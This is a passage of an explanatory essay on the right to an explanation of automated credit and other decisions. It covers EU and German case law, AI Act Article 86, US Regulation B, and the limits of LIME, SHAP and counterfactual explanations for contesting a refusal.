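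The Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 in light of these rights. People can't make full use of a right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the main purpose of the explanation is to enable them to respond. If CK found out that her address had counted against her, she could point out that it was out of date and argue that her neighbours' unpaid bills aren't evidence of whether she pays her own.

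In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court held that calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. This addressed an argument D&B might have made, that it had decided nothing because the operator refused the contract. Without that ruling, D&B could send a refused customer to the operator for an explanation, and the operator, which doesn't know how the score was calculated, could send her back.

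CK still has a right only to an explanation, not to a justification. D&B has to tell her what it did with her data, but it doesn't have to convince her that age or address is a fair basis for judging anyone. Article 22 doesn't say which objections should succeed either, so the human who reviews her case could hear her objections and still confirm the refusal.

The explanation still helps her find a norm that the company may have broken. According to the Court, one purpose of the right of access is to let people check that an organisation uses their personal data lawfully. Someone who knows that her score depended on her sex can go to a discrimination lawyer, even if the company never defends using it.

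### Whether "actually applied" means faithful

"Actually applied" is hard to read as anything but a requirement that explanations be faithful, though the Court doesn't use that word. The letter blaming Marta's debts would break this rule, because the bank never applied its debt policy to her.

The way the Court of Justice handled D&B's contradictory information supports this reading. If D&B never gave CK the profile behind the refusal, she can demand to see it. If that profile differs from the one D&B said it got by weighting her data equally, D&B also has to explain the difference and the procedure that produced the actual result, and it can't satisfy her right by explaining a calculation that wasn't used.

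It is less clear how exact the explanation must be, because the Court does not specify how much a company may omit or simplify. A description of the simple debt rule, which matches the bank's model in 95 of 100 cases, would be concise and intelligible, but it would give the principles of an approximation rather than those of the model.

The Vienna judges also asked whether the information had to be detailed enough for CK to check that it was true. Their expert had proposed that D&B give her a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. With enough information about the people on the list, she could check whether those with data similar to hers had received similar scores.

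The Court of Justice answered this question together with two others and did not give CK such a list. She is entitled to a true explanation but has no separate right to the material she would need to test it, so she is left to look for contradictions. CK found one because the company's favorable account of her credit standing didn't fit the refusal. Marta would find no contradiction in the debt letter, because her repayments really are high.

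A data protection authority could do more, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs from a company. A court can also appoint an expert, as the Vienna judges did. With the formula and Marta's three inputs, the authority or the expert could recalculate her score with and without the postcode deduction. The bank would also need to have kept the version of the model it used on the day, because a later version may give a different score.

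### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a company's business or trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which must weigh the interests on both sides in each case and decide how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes personal data about others, as the expert's list of scores would.

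This gives CK a better position than the American defendant in Loomis, where the courts let a commercial algorithm stay unexplained. An Austrian judge might also decide that CK can't see D&B's weights, but would have to look at them first. The Vienna judges had also asked whether a court could use the procedure to verify the company's account. The answer covers only the weighing of interests, but a judge who has both the formula and the company's explanation of it can compare them.

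The procedure is slow, though. CK won her first ruling in October 2019, and the Court of Justice answered the Vienna judges more than five years later. Even then it only interpreted the law, and the Vienna court still had to decide what D&B must do.

### SCHUFA's four claimants

Four Germans have since tried to use the same right against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the bureau had told them their scores, their rating levels, the probability that they would meet their obligations, and the types of data it had used, each with a default risk. They also wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated these figures. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered it to tell them more. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside those judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden.

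SCHUFA won less than this suggests. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports from the written reasons that if a score was decisive for a refusal, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't withhold that explanation simply by calling its method a business secret. In 2014 the same court had let SCHUFA keep its weights secret.

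Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the letters of 2023 would not meet this duty, but the judges left it to Dresden to decide how much detail would be enough. The letters did not show how much each factor changed the score. If Marta's bank told her only that her address data carried an increased risk, she would not know whether this had taken 4 points off her score or 40.

The duty to explain arises only if a company relied on the score for a decision with significant effects, such as refusing a contract. The customer has to prove this, although she can't see how the company made its decision. The judges made this easier by having courts presume that the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company that turned her down soon afterwards. According to Rijo, the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof.

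Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption and compares it to inferring lightning from thunder. But she objects that people now get an explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. She thinks the judges have reduced a right to know how others use one's data to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

The German judges' position is stronger if the explanation serves only to contest a decision, because without a decision there is nothing to contest. But the right of access in EU law is also meant to let people check their data and how others use them. Someone about to look for a flat would want to find a harmful error before a landlord sees it. Restricting explanations to people who have already lost something also makes general faults in the scoring harder to spot, since each person can ask only about her own case.

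Rijo also reports that the judges doubted whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the bureau calculates only for consumers themselves. A person may therefore see a good base score and still lose a contract because SCHUFA calculated a worse score for the company. She would then be in much the same position as CK and would need an explanation of the score the company received.

German courts had been slow to accept the European judgments. Three weeks before the October rulings, Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that the civil courts had mostly carried on as before and were finding new arguments for their old position. The October rulings make some of those arguments harder to use. The rulings concern letters about an old scoring model. SCHUFA is replacing that model with a score based on twelve published criteria,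 but the rules on when it must explain a score will apply to the new model too.

### A list of forbidden inputs

If Marta lived in Germany, she might now also have a law to cite against her postcode deduction. A new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) reports that credit scores may no longer use a person's age, sex, name, account movements or address data. Such a list makes an explanation much more useful, because an applicant who learns that her address lowered her score could cite the statute without having to argue about fairness.

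The list applies less broadly than that summary implies. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the German data protection authorities argue that section 37a only creates an exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions, and that a lender has to follow the list if it wants to use this exception. The exceptions for contracts and consent remain, so Marta's bank could try to show that its automated scoring was necessary for the loan contract. The authorities would still expect the bank to consider the list when assessing whether it may use her postcode at all.

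### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right to an explanation may not apply when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer at Marta's bank really considered her application and weighed the score as one factor among several, the decision would not be fully automated, and the bank could argue that it didn't owe her an explanation of the score. Herbert, the hiring manager who had to decide whether to follow a system's advice about April, might make the same argument to her.

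Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk uses, so Marta and April could both ask for an explanation.

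The two rights also apply to different companies. CK had to ask D&B how it had calculated her score, whereas Article 86 would let her ask the mobile operator that used it. The operator knows its own threshold and whatever else it considered, but it may know little about how D&B produced the score. Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", so courts may not read it as strictly as Article 15. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

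The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those rules, mainly duties to design, test and supervise the systems, are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing only the first three sections of Chapter III. If the final text kept that wording, Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

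A lender could still refuse to answer before December 2027. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is in a postponed section, so the lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Marta could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and was not part of the proposed delay. Her reading gives the separate date some effect, but a court could reasonably accept the lender's.

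### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice, which either states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so it doesn't depend on how much the loan officer relied on the credit score.

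The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. This would rule out the debt letter in Marta's case.

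Under the commentary, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for refusing her a loan, the lender has to tell her so, even if the reason looks silly and she may not see what it has to do with repayment. Hal's doctor, by contrast, might not have mentioned the badminton that led a program to recommend palliative care.

But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Marta's notice could give her place of residence as a reason without mentioning the 40 points or that she would have passed without the deduction. That would give her a starting point for a complaint. The European explanation should tell her more about how the bank used her postcode, though the American notice is quicker and covers more credit decisions.

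The lender also has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. It accepts comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average among either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Marta's bank uses three inputs and could list them all. If it used 100 inputs, her postcode might be among the top four by one comparison but not the other, and a notice based on either comparison would follow the commentary.

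The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has applied these rules to AI. In a 2022 circular, it said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific reasons for their decisions. It also warned that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, which may not be possible for some models. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that reason doesn't reflect the real one.

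The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so anyone citing either circular should check its current status. Even without the circulars, a lender would owe Marta's American counterpart specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them and make no exception for complicated models.

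## One loan refusal explained by several methods

A lender that owes applicants accurate reasons needs a way to get them from a model that nobody can read. Most available methods feed the model altered versions of an application and summarise how its output changes, without examining its internal workings. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, turn the results into feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one decision. Counterfactual methods look for a changed application that the model would have accepted.

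An invented case shows what each method reports. A lender refuses applicants who earn less than €2,000 a month and have defaulted on a debt in the past year, and accepts everyone else. Nadia earns €1,800 and defaulted in March, so the lender refuses her. A rule this short could be explained in a letter without any special method, but because we know the rule, we can check each method's answer against it.

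### LIME fits a simple formula to similar cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply among cases close to the one in question. LIME first describes the case by features that people understand, here "low income" and "recent default". It makes altered copies by switching some of these features off at random and asks the model for its output on each copy. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by making the following total as small as possible:

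Σ closeness of the copy to the original × (model's output − formula's output)²

The weights in the fitted formula are the explanation. Whoever runs LIME decides how many features the formula may use and how quickly a copy counts for less in the fit as it becomes less similar to the original.

Nadia's application has only four versions. The model outputs 1, a refusal, if she has both a low income and a recent default, and 0 otherwise. If LIME treats all four versions as equally close, the best formula is −0.25, plus 0.5 for a low income, plus 0.5 for a recent default. This gives Nadia 0.75 instead of 1, because no weighted sum of the two features can match an "and" rule on all four versions. If LIME ignores the version that differs from hers in both features, the best formula is −1, plus 1 for each feature. This matches the other three versions exactly and correctly shows that removing either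 feature alone would have got her the loan.

### SHAP averages over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted Lloyd Shapley's game-theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, starts from a reference, such as another person's application, and replaces its inputs, one at a time, with Nadia's. It credits each input with the resulting change in the output.

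Suppose the reference is someone with a good income and no default. If the income changes first, the output stays at 0, and the default then moves it to 1 and gets all the credit. If the default changes first, the income gets all the credit. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each input scores one half. For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

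The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have Nadia's values and the rest have the reference's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which input i comes right after the inputs in S, and the second is what i adds in those orders. For Nadia's income there are two sets, the empty one and the one containing her default. Each accounts for half the orders, so the score for income is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. With 20 inputs there would be 524,288 sets for each input, so programs often estimate the scores.

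Tajouri and colleagues give an example of what a loan officer might see. The average risk score is 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job takes off 0.1, so the applicant scores 0.8 and the bank refuses the loan.

### Half the blame or all of it

Nadia's scores depend heavily on the reference:

| Compared with | Low income | Recent default |
|---|---|---|
| someone who has neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
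| someone who has only the default | 1 | 0 |
| someone who has only the low income | 0 | 1 |
| 100 past applicants, of whom 40 have a low income, 10 a recent default and 5 both | 0.325 | 0.625 |

In the last row, SHAP compares Nadia's output with the average for a whole group, as is common in practice. The lender refuses 5 of the 100 people in the group, so the scores add up to 0.95, the difference between her output and the average. The default gets a higher score than the low income because it is rarer in this group.

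None of these rows contains a calculation error. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties they want. The scores must add up to the output, a missing input must score nothing, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof applies only once somebody has fixed how to calculate v(S), and that this choice has its own consequences. Merrick and Taly show in *The Explanation Game* (2019) that subtle differences in the set-up can change the scores substantially.

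Merrick and Taly suggest reading the scores as contrastive explanations, which answer "why this rather than that?" Suppose Nadia's brother also defaulted, but he earns more and got a loan. If she asks why the lender treated them differently, the answer is her income. If she instead compares herself with a colleague on the same pay who has never defaulted, the answer is her default. Both answers are right, so a score is hard to interpret unless the lender also names the reference. Ideally Nadia would choose the reference, because she knows which comparison bothers her. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing how it treats poor people could compare her only with other low earners, and her income would then score zero.

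### The change that would have been enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by giving the smallest change to the application that would reverse it, instead of dividing the blame among the applicant's details. A program searches for that change. In their example, an applicant is told that she was refused because she earned £30,000 a year, and that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000.

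Nadia would have got the loan if she had earned €200 more a month, or if she had not defaulted in the past year. To decide which change is smaller, the program has to compare euros with defaults, and the lender's rule provides no way to convert one into the other. Wachter and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They think that several counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, and that the choice of which to give should take account of what the person can change. Nadia can't undo the default, but she can wait until it is a year old.

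If the lender gives her both counterfactuals, she learns that either change would have been enough. She couldn't learn this from a score of one half for each factor. If the lender gives her only the one about income, it is still true, but she may ask for a raise when she could have waited.

### Four answers about one person

Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these choices matter most when the two sides want different things. They call a setting cooperative if everyone has the same goal, for example when engineers look for faults in their own model, or when a company works with doctors to build a skin cancer detection tool that the doctors will use. In an adversarial setting, such as a dispute over a refused loan, interests conflict, and the bank will prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

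To show how much choice the bank has, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on the Adult-Income data, which come from the 1994 US census. The model uses 12 facts about a person to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and it is right 87 per cent of the time. They then applied four explanation methods to its prediction for one person: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, which derives its scores from counterfactuals. The scores differed markedly. One version of SHAP gave the person's age a high score, while DiCE gave capital gains the highest.

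Bordt and colleagues accept that the four methods measure different things and needn't agree. Their point is that a bank could defend any of them as a reasonable choice. Even with one method, the bank can choose among many settings and reference datasets. In one of their constructed examples, changing the reference dataset moves almost all the weight from one input to the other. The bank could often choose among many counterfactuals too. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records with 20 inputs.

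Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On medical records of diabetes patients, two models agreed in 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. In the German Credit data, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals for a typical person also worked for a second model that made the same decision. A bank that retrains its model could therefore give the same applicant the same decision but different reasons. The most worrying result is that, on a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to use SHAP explanations to tell a properly trained model from one trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. Someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing useful.

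Several groups of researchers have shown that explanation providers can also manipulate these methods. But a bank that wants a convenient explanation may not need to, because it can often find one among the standard options.

### Why there is no single true reason

Bordt and colleagues conclude that there is generally no single true reason for a complex model's decision. Even an expert who examined every part of the model couldn't find one, because there is no single correct way to work out how much each input contributed. They compare this to sorting data into groups, where two different groupings can be equally reasonable.

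Nadia's case shows that blame can be divided in more than one way even when a rule has only two inputs and we know it completely. Her lender can print the rule and leave the blame undivided. A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs can't print it in a letter, so the explanation method has to summarise the model, and the summary depends on choices that the model doesn't determine.

Several explanations can be faithful to the same decision, but that doesn't excuse a lender for giving an unfaithful one. A letter that gave Nadia's age as the reason would be false, because the rule doesn't use age. The letter that cited Marta's debts was false for the same reason.

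An explanation that is faithful to the model can also miss a cause that the model has no data on. Bordt and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses a disease from age and blood pressure. The real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. An explanation method might report age as the cause, since it can only use the model's inputs. This problem exists even when doctors and developers fully cooperate.

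### What an examiner can check

An outside examiner could try to protect applicants. Bordt and colleagues first consider an examiner who can submit any application and see both the decision and the explanation. She can check whether the two are consistent, for instance whether changing the factors named in the explanation changes the decision. She can also check whether the explanation stays much the same when she changes an irrelevant detail. These checks would expose a letter that gave Nadia's age as a reason for the refusal, but they couldn't establish whether her income accounts for half of the refusal or all of it. Access to the source code and training data wouldn't settle that either, although it would let the examiner see how the lender had set up its explanations.

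Bordt and colleagues therefore advise the examiner to ignore the explanations and test the decisions. For example, she could compare refusal rates for men and women on data that she, not the bank, has chosen. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but they go too far in calling the explanations useless once an examiner can query the model. If a bank's decisions are sound but its letters are false, testing the decisions will reveal nothing wrong, so somebody has to test the letters as well.

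Applicants might also pool their decisions and explanations and check them without the lender's help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove that this can take a very large number of cases. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region of similar applications where it is supposed to hold. To test the rule, the group needs several members whose applications fall in the same region. The number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the region's share of all applications, so halving that share about doubles the number.

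With many inputs, these regions can be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset where, with 20 inputs, every explanation of a common type either gets at least a sixth of the cases in its region wrong or covers no more than about one case in a billion. No group of applicants could check an explanation that covers so few cases. Their definition of an explanation doesn't cover SHAP, whose scores don't come with a region. A list of other people's scores, like the one the court's expert proposed for CK in the Austrian credit case, would work much better for a model with a handful of inputs than for one with hundreds. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is an auditor with more access to the model itself.

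### What the scores can't tell an applicant

Nadia probably cares less about how much each input contributed to the refusal than about whether a raise would get her the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP can't reliably answer questions like this for complex models. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference, and if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method popular for neural networks.

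The proof shows that any score for an input can occur with any response of the output to small changes in that input, provided that the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell how the model responds to such changes. In the worst case, her conclusions about the effect of a change are no better than random guesses.

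Changing "and" to "or" in the lender's rule shows how this happens. The lender would then refuse anyone with a low income or a recent default. Nadia would again score one half for each factor when compared with someone who has neither, because whichever factor came first would now get all the credit. Yet a raise of €200 would get her the loan under the "and" rule but not under the "or" rule. LIME can distinguish the two rules if it uses only versions with at most one change, since it then gives each factor a weight of 1 under the "and" rule and 0 under the "or" rule.

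A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications, and tested how well each method could show whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and some other methods that use only nearby cases did much better on some of the tabular data, but not on images. For a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, all these methods get the direction of an effect right.

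Bilodeau and colleagues also cite earlier findings that one version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones, can give a high score to an input the model ignores. Suppose Marta's bank had passed her debt repayments to the model, and the model ignored them. If people in low-scoring postcodes tend to have high repayments, knowing hers would make a low score seem more likely, so this version could attribute part of her low score to her repayments.

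They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In one example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and at least a 90 per cent chance of catching a real effect. This works only if the model's output can't change too abruptly. Nadia can't run any queries herself, though a bank could easily run that many.

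### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues extended these limits to more methods, including counterfactuals. They revised their results in November 2026. When Nadia is refused, she knows one decision the model made, and many possible models would have made the same one. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that was still possible before she received it.

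By this test, she learns nothing from the common methods if all she knows is that the model may be arbitrarily complex. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees, which classify cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, unless she knows a limit on the number of questions in a row. Collecting many explanations or calculating them more exactly doesn't help. The results hold even when the lender is completely honest, so they are stronger than an argument about incentives.

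A counterfactual may guarantee the decision only for the exact application it describes. This result is more surprising, because a counterfactual seems to tell an applicant exactly what to do. Suppose Nadia's lender switches to a complex model and tells her truthfully that she would have got the loan on €2,000 a month. If she then finds a job that pays €2,050, she could still be refused, because a sufficiently irregular model could accept €2,000 and refuse €2,050. She would learn more if she knew the counterfactual was the closest one, because every application closer to hers would then also fail. But the search programs people use in practice don't provide that certainty.

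This strengthens the case made in 2022 by Bordt and colleagues, who showed that explanations disagree and that a bank can exploit this. Günther and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from the complexity of the models, so better explanation methods wouldn't remove it. As a remedy, they suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, Nadia's lender could promise to accept her on any income between €2,000 and €3,000 if nothing else changed. That would be more useful to her than the single figure, and the lender can test it before promising.

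However, Günther and colleagues set a strict standard, which an explanation fails unless it rules something out with certainty. A bank's model is unlikely to be as erratic as the ones in their proofs, so an applicant who follows a counterfactual may usually get the loan. They leave for future research what people could conclude with high probability after seeing many explanations. Their results cover only tabular data, not language models.

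### Developers who want the truth

These methods can still help a developer find out what is wrong with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed model to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same pictures with LIME marking the parts that had influenced the predictions. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The change is large, though some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME.

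In another test, a program classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94 per cent of the time on messages from the same collection, but only 57 per cent on real websites. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to pick out words the program should ignore. After three rounds, which took less than 11 minutes of work in total, the retrained programs did much better on the websites.

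A developer only needs a good lead from an explanation, because she can test it by removing the suspicious word and retraining the program. If the lead is wrong, she loses a few minutes. Nadia can't retrain anything and might lose a year to a wrong lead. The developer also has no reason to pick the most flattering of several explanations. A bank could use LIME internally to find a postcode deduction like Marta's, even if applicants would be unwise to rely on the LIME scores it chose to send them.

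Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME's faithfulness. They used models simple enough that they knew which words mattered, at most ten in any text, and LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. This result fits the later theory, since the methods work best on simple models, which are also the ones that need them least.

### Models that people can read

Günther and colleagues recall that Rudin called in 2019 for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin wanted high-stakes decisions to use models that people can read. Nadia's case supports this. If the lender prints its rule, she sees that applicants fail only if they have both a low income and a recent default, and she can work out what a raise or a few months' wait would do. She no longer needs to know whether her income accounts for half of the refusal or all of it.

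A lender that uses a readable model still has some discretion, because several such models may predict equally well and the lender can pick the one whose rule looks best. But it would then decide applications by that rule, whereas a convenient post-hoc explanation leaves the actual rule unchanged. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to abuse in adversarial settings, but they knew of no research that had tested this.

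Rudin's proposal is easiest to accept where a readable model predicts about as well as a complex one. Bordt and colleagues ran their experiments to compare explanations, but the results also provide some evidence on this. On the German Credit data, logistic regression, a readable model, was right 74 per cent of the time and a complex model 76 per cent. On the diabetes data, a simple linear model was right 71 per cent of the time and a complex one 74 per cent. On the breast cancer data, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that even the neural networks they trained on tabular data had learned fairly simple rules, which would help to explain such small gaps.

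A small gap in accuracy can still matter. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, two percentage points would mean 2,000 more mistakes, including some refusals of people who would have repaid. These public datasets are also small, and a complex model may gain more from a bank's millions of records. The gap may therefore differ between lenders, and each can measure it by training both kinds of model on its own data. A lender that then chose the complex model could at least tell an auditor how much accuracy it had gained by using a rule that Nadia can't read.

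## What evidence would overturn a refusal

An applicant who can read a lender's rule may understand why she was refused and still think the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what she would have to show to get it reversed. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, which researchers have studied far more. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the decision and asks what she could change to get a better one, while an applicant contesting it thinks it may be wrong and looks for evidence.

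Nadia's lender refused her because she earns €1,800 a month and defaulted on a debt in March. If she waits until the default is a year old and reapplies, that is recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues expect recourse to change the facts as well as the decision, so by then Nadia should also be more likely to repay. If she contests the refusal, she claims that the lender should have accepted her original application.

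A model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on the German Credit data refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have granted one of 1,382. Asking for 38 more would have reversed the decision, even though borrowing more doesn't make anyone likelier to repay. This doesn't prove the refusal was wrong, but it is a reason to be suspicious of the model.

### What makes a refusal wrong

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it has to estimate who they are. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches what the applicant would actually do. They call it epistemically correct if it is the right decision given her true data and the risk the lender is willing to take. The lender expresses that risk as a threshold τ and should lend when:

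P(she repays | her data) > τ

The actual decision can differ from this because the lender uses a model's estimate of the probability and the data it has on file. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and 85 of every 100 applicants with a particular set of data would repay. Accepting all 100 is epistemically correct because 85 per cent is above the threshold, but 15 of those decisions are normatively incorrect because those applicants would not repay.

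The word "normatively" can mislead here, because the norm is only the lender's own aim, whether or not anyone else would defend it. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections to how the lender decides, including Marta's complaint about the 40 points she lost for her postcode. If people in her district do default more often, the deduction may be epistemically correct and still unfair to her. But the narrower approach has a practical advantage, because most disputes never reach a court and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own principles.

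### Why a strange explanation isn't enough

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three explanation methods and pair each with a rule of thumb that people use to spot mistakes. They assume that these rules are correct.

For counterfactuals, the rule is that nearly identical applications should get the same decision. If that holds for loans of 1,344 and 1,382, the model got one of them wrong. But the mistake could be the acceptance. In their artificial example, the threshold is 50 per cent and the model doubles every low probability. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of repaying gets an estimate of 40 and a correct refusal. Someone with a 26 per cent chance gets 52 and a loan that the lender should have refused. (They use 25 per cent, which lands exactly on the threshold and so, by their own definition, leads to another refusal.)

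This step is sound, but the applicant gains more from it than they acknowledge. The lender can't defend both decisions. If it stands by the acceptance at 1,382, it has to reverse the refusal at 1,344. Otherwise it has to admit it would lend to people it shouldn't, which would be embarrassing but wouldn't get her the loan.

LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight for the same applicant, which contradicts the rule of thumb that asking for more money shouldn't make repayment likelier. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's estimate must then be wrong for some similar application, provided that LIME varies the inputs independently and its formula fits the model closely enough. This is weaker evidence than the counterfactual, because a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. If the threshold is 50 per cent and the model estimates 80 per cent for someone whose true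 chance of repaying is 60 per cent, she gets the loan either way.

The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in similar cases. The matching rule of thumb gives conditions that are enough for the opposite decision. Here too, Freiesleben and colleagues conclude only that there is a mistake somewhere nearby. But their theorem assumes that the rule covers the applicant. If the rule is correct, the lender should have accepted her, so her own refusal is wrong. Their counterexample avoids this only by using a person whom the rule doesn't cover. This correction adds little to the case for explanations, however, because she could make the same argument with just the rule and the refusal letter. She would have difficulty proving that the rule has no exceptions. For example, heavy debts can outweigh a very high salary, which many people think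 is enough for a loan.

The German Credit example doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. Its model was right 68 per cent of the time, while accepting every applicant would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately overfitted the model and chose the most striking case among the refused applicants.

Their main conclusion still holds for counterfactuals and LIME: a conflict with common sense is a reason to look further, but doesn't by itself justify reversing the decision. An explanation can also lead to better evidence. If the lender tells Nadia it refused her partly because of a default in March, she can check whether the default is hers.

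### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think warrant reversal. Each requires different access:

| Evidence | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|
| Wrong data | her own file, and the model's decision on the corrected data |
| Disagreement between equally good models | the decisions of other models, which the lender has to train |
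| Facts the model didn't consider | no access to the model, but someone who can hear her and change the decision |

Suppose the default in Nadia's file belongs to another woman with the same name. Her lender refuses only people who have both a low income and a recent default, so correcting the file reverses the decision. She can work this out because she knows the rule. If the model were opaque, Freiesleben and colleagues would let her submit a limited number of altered applications and see the results. Correcting the file wouldn't be enough if the lender refused anyone with a low income or a recent default, because Nadia's income would still rule her out.

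This argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected application. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender could deny this only by doubting the model it relies on. That seems fair, since the lender uses the same model to accept other applicants.

The second kind of evidence exists because training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that predict equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose Nadia's lender, which uses an opaque model, trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 60 refuse her while 40 accept her. If she deserves the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 40 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

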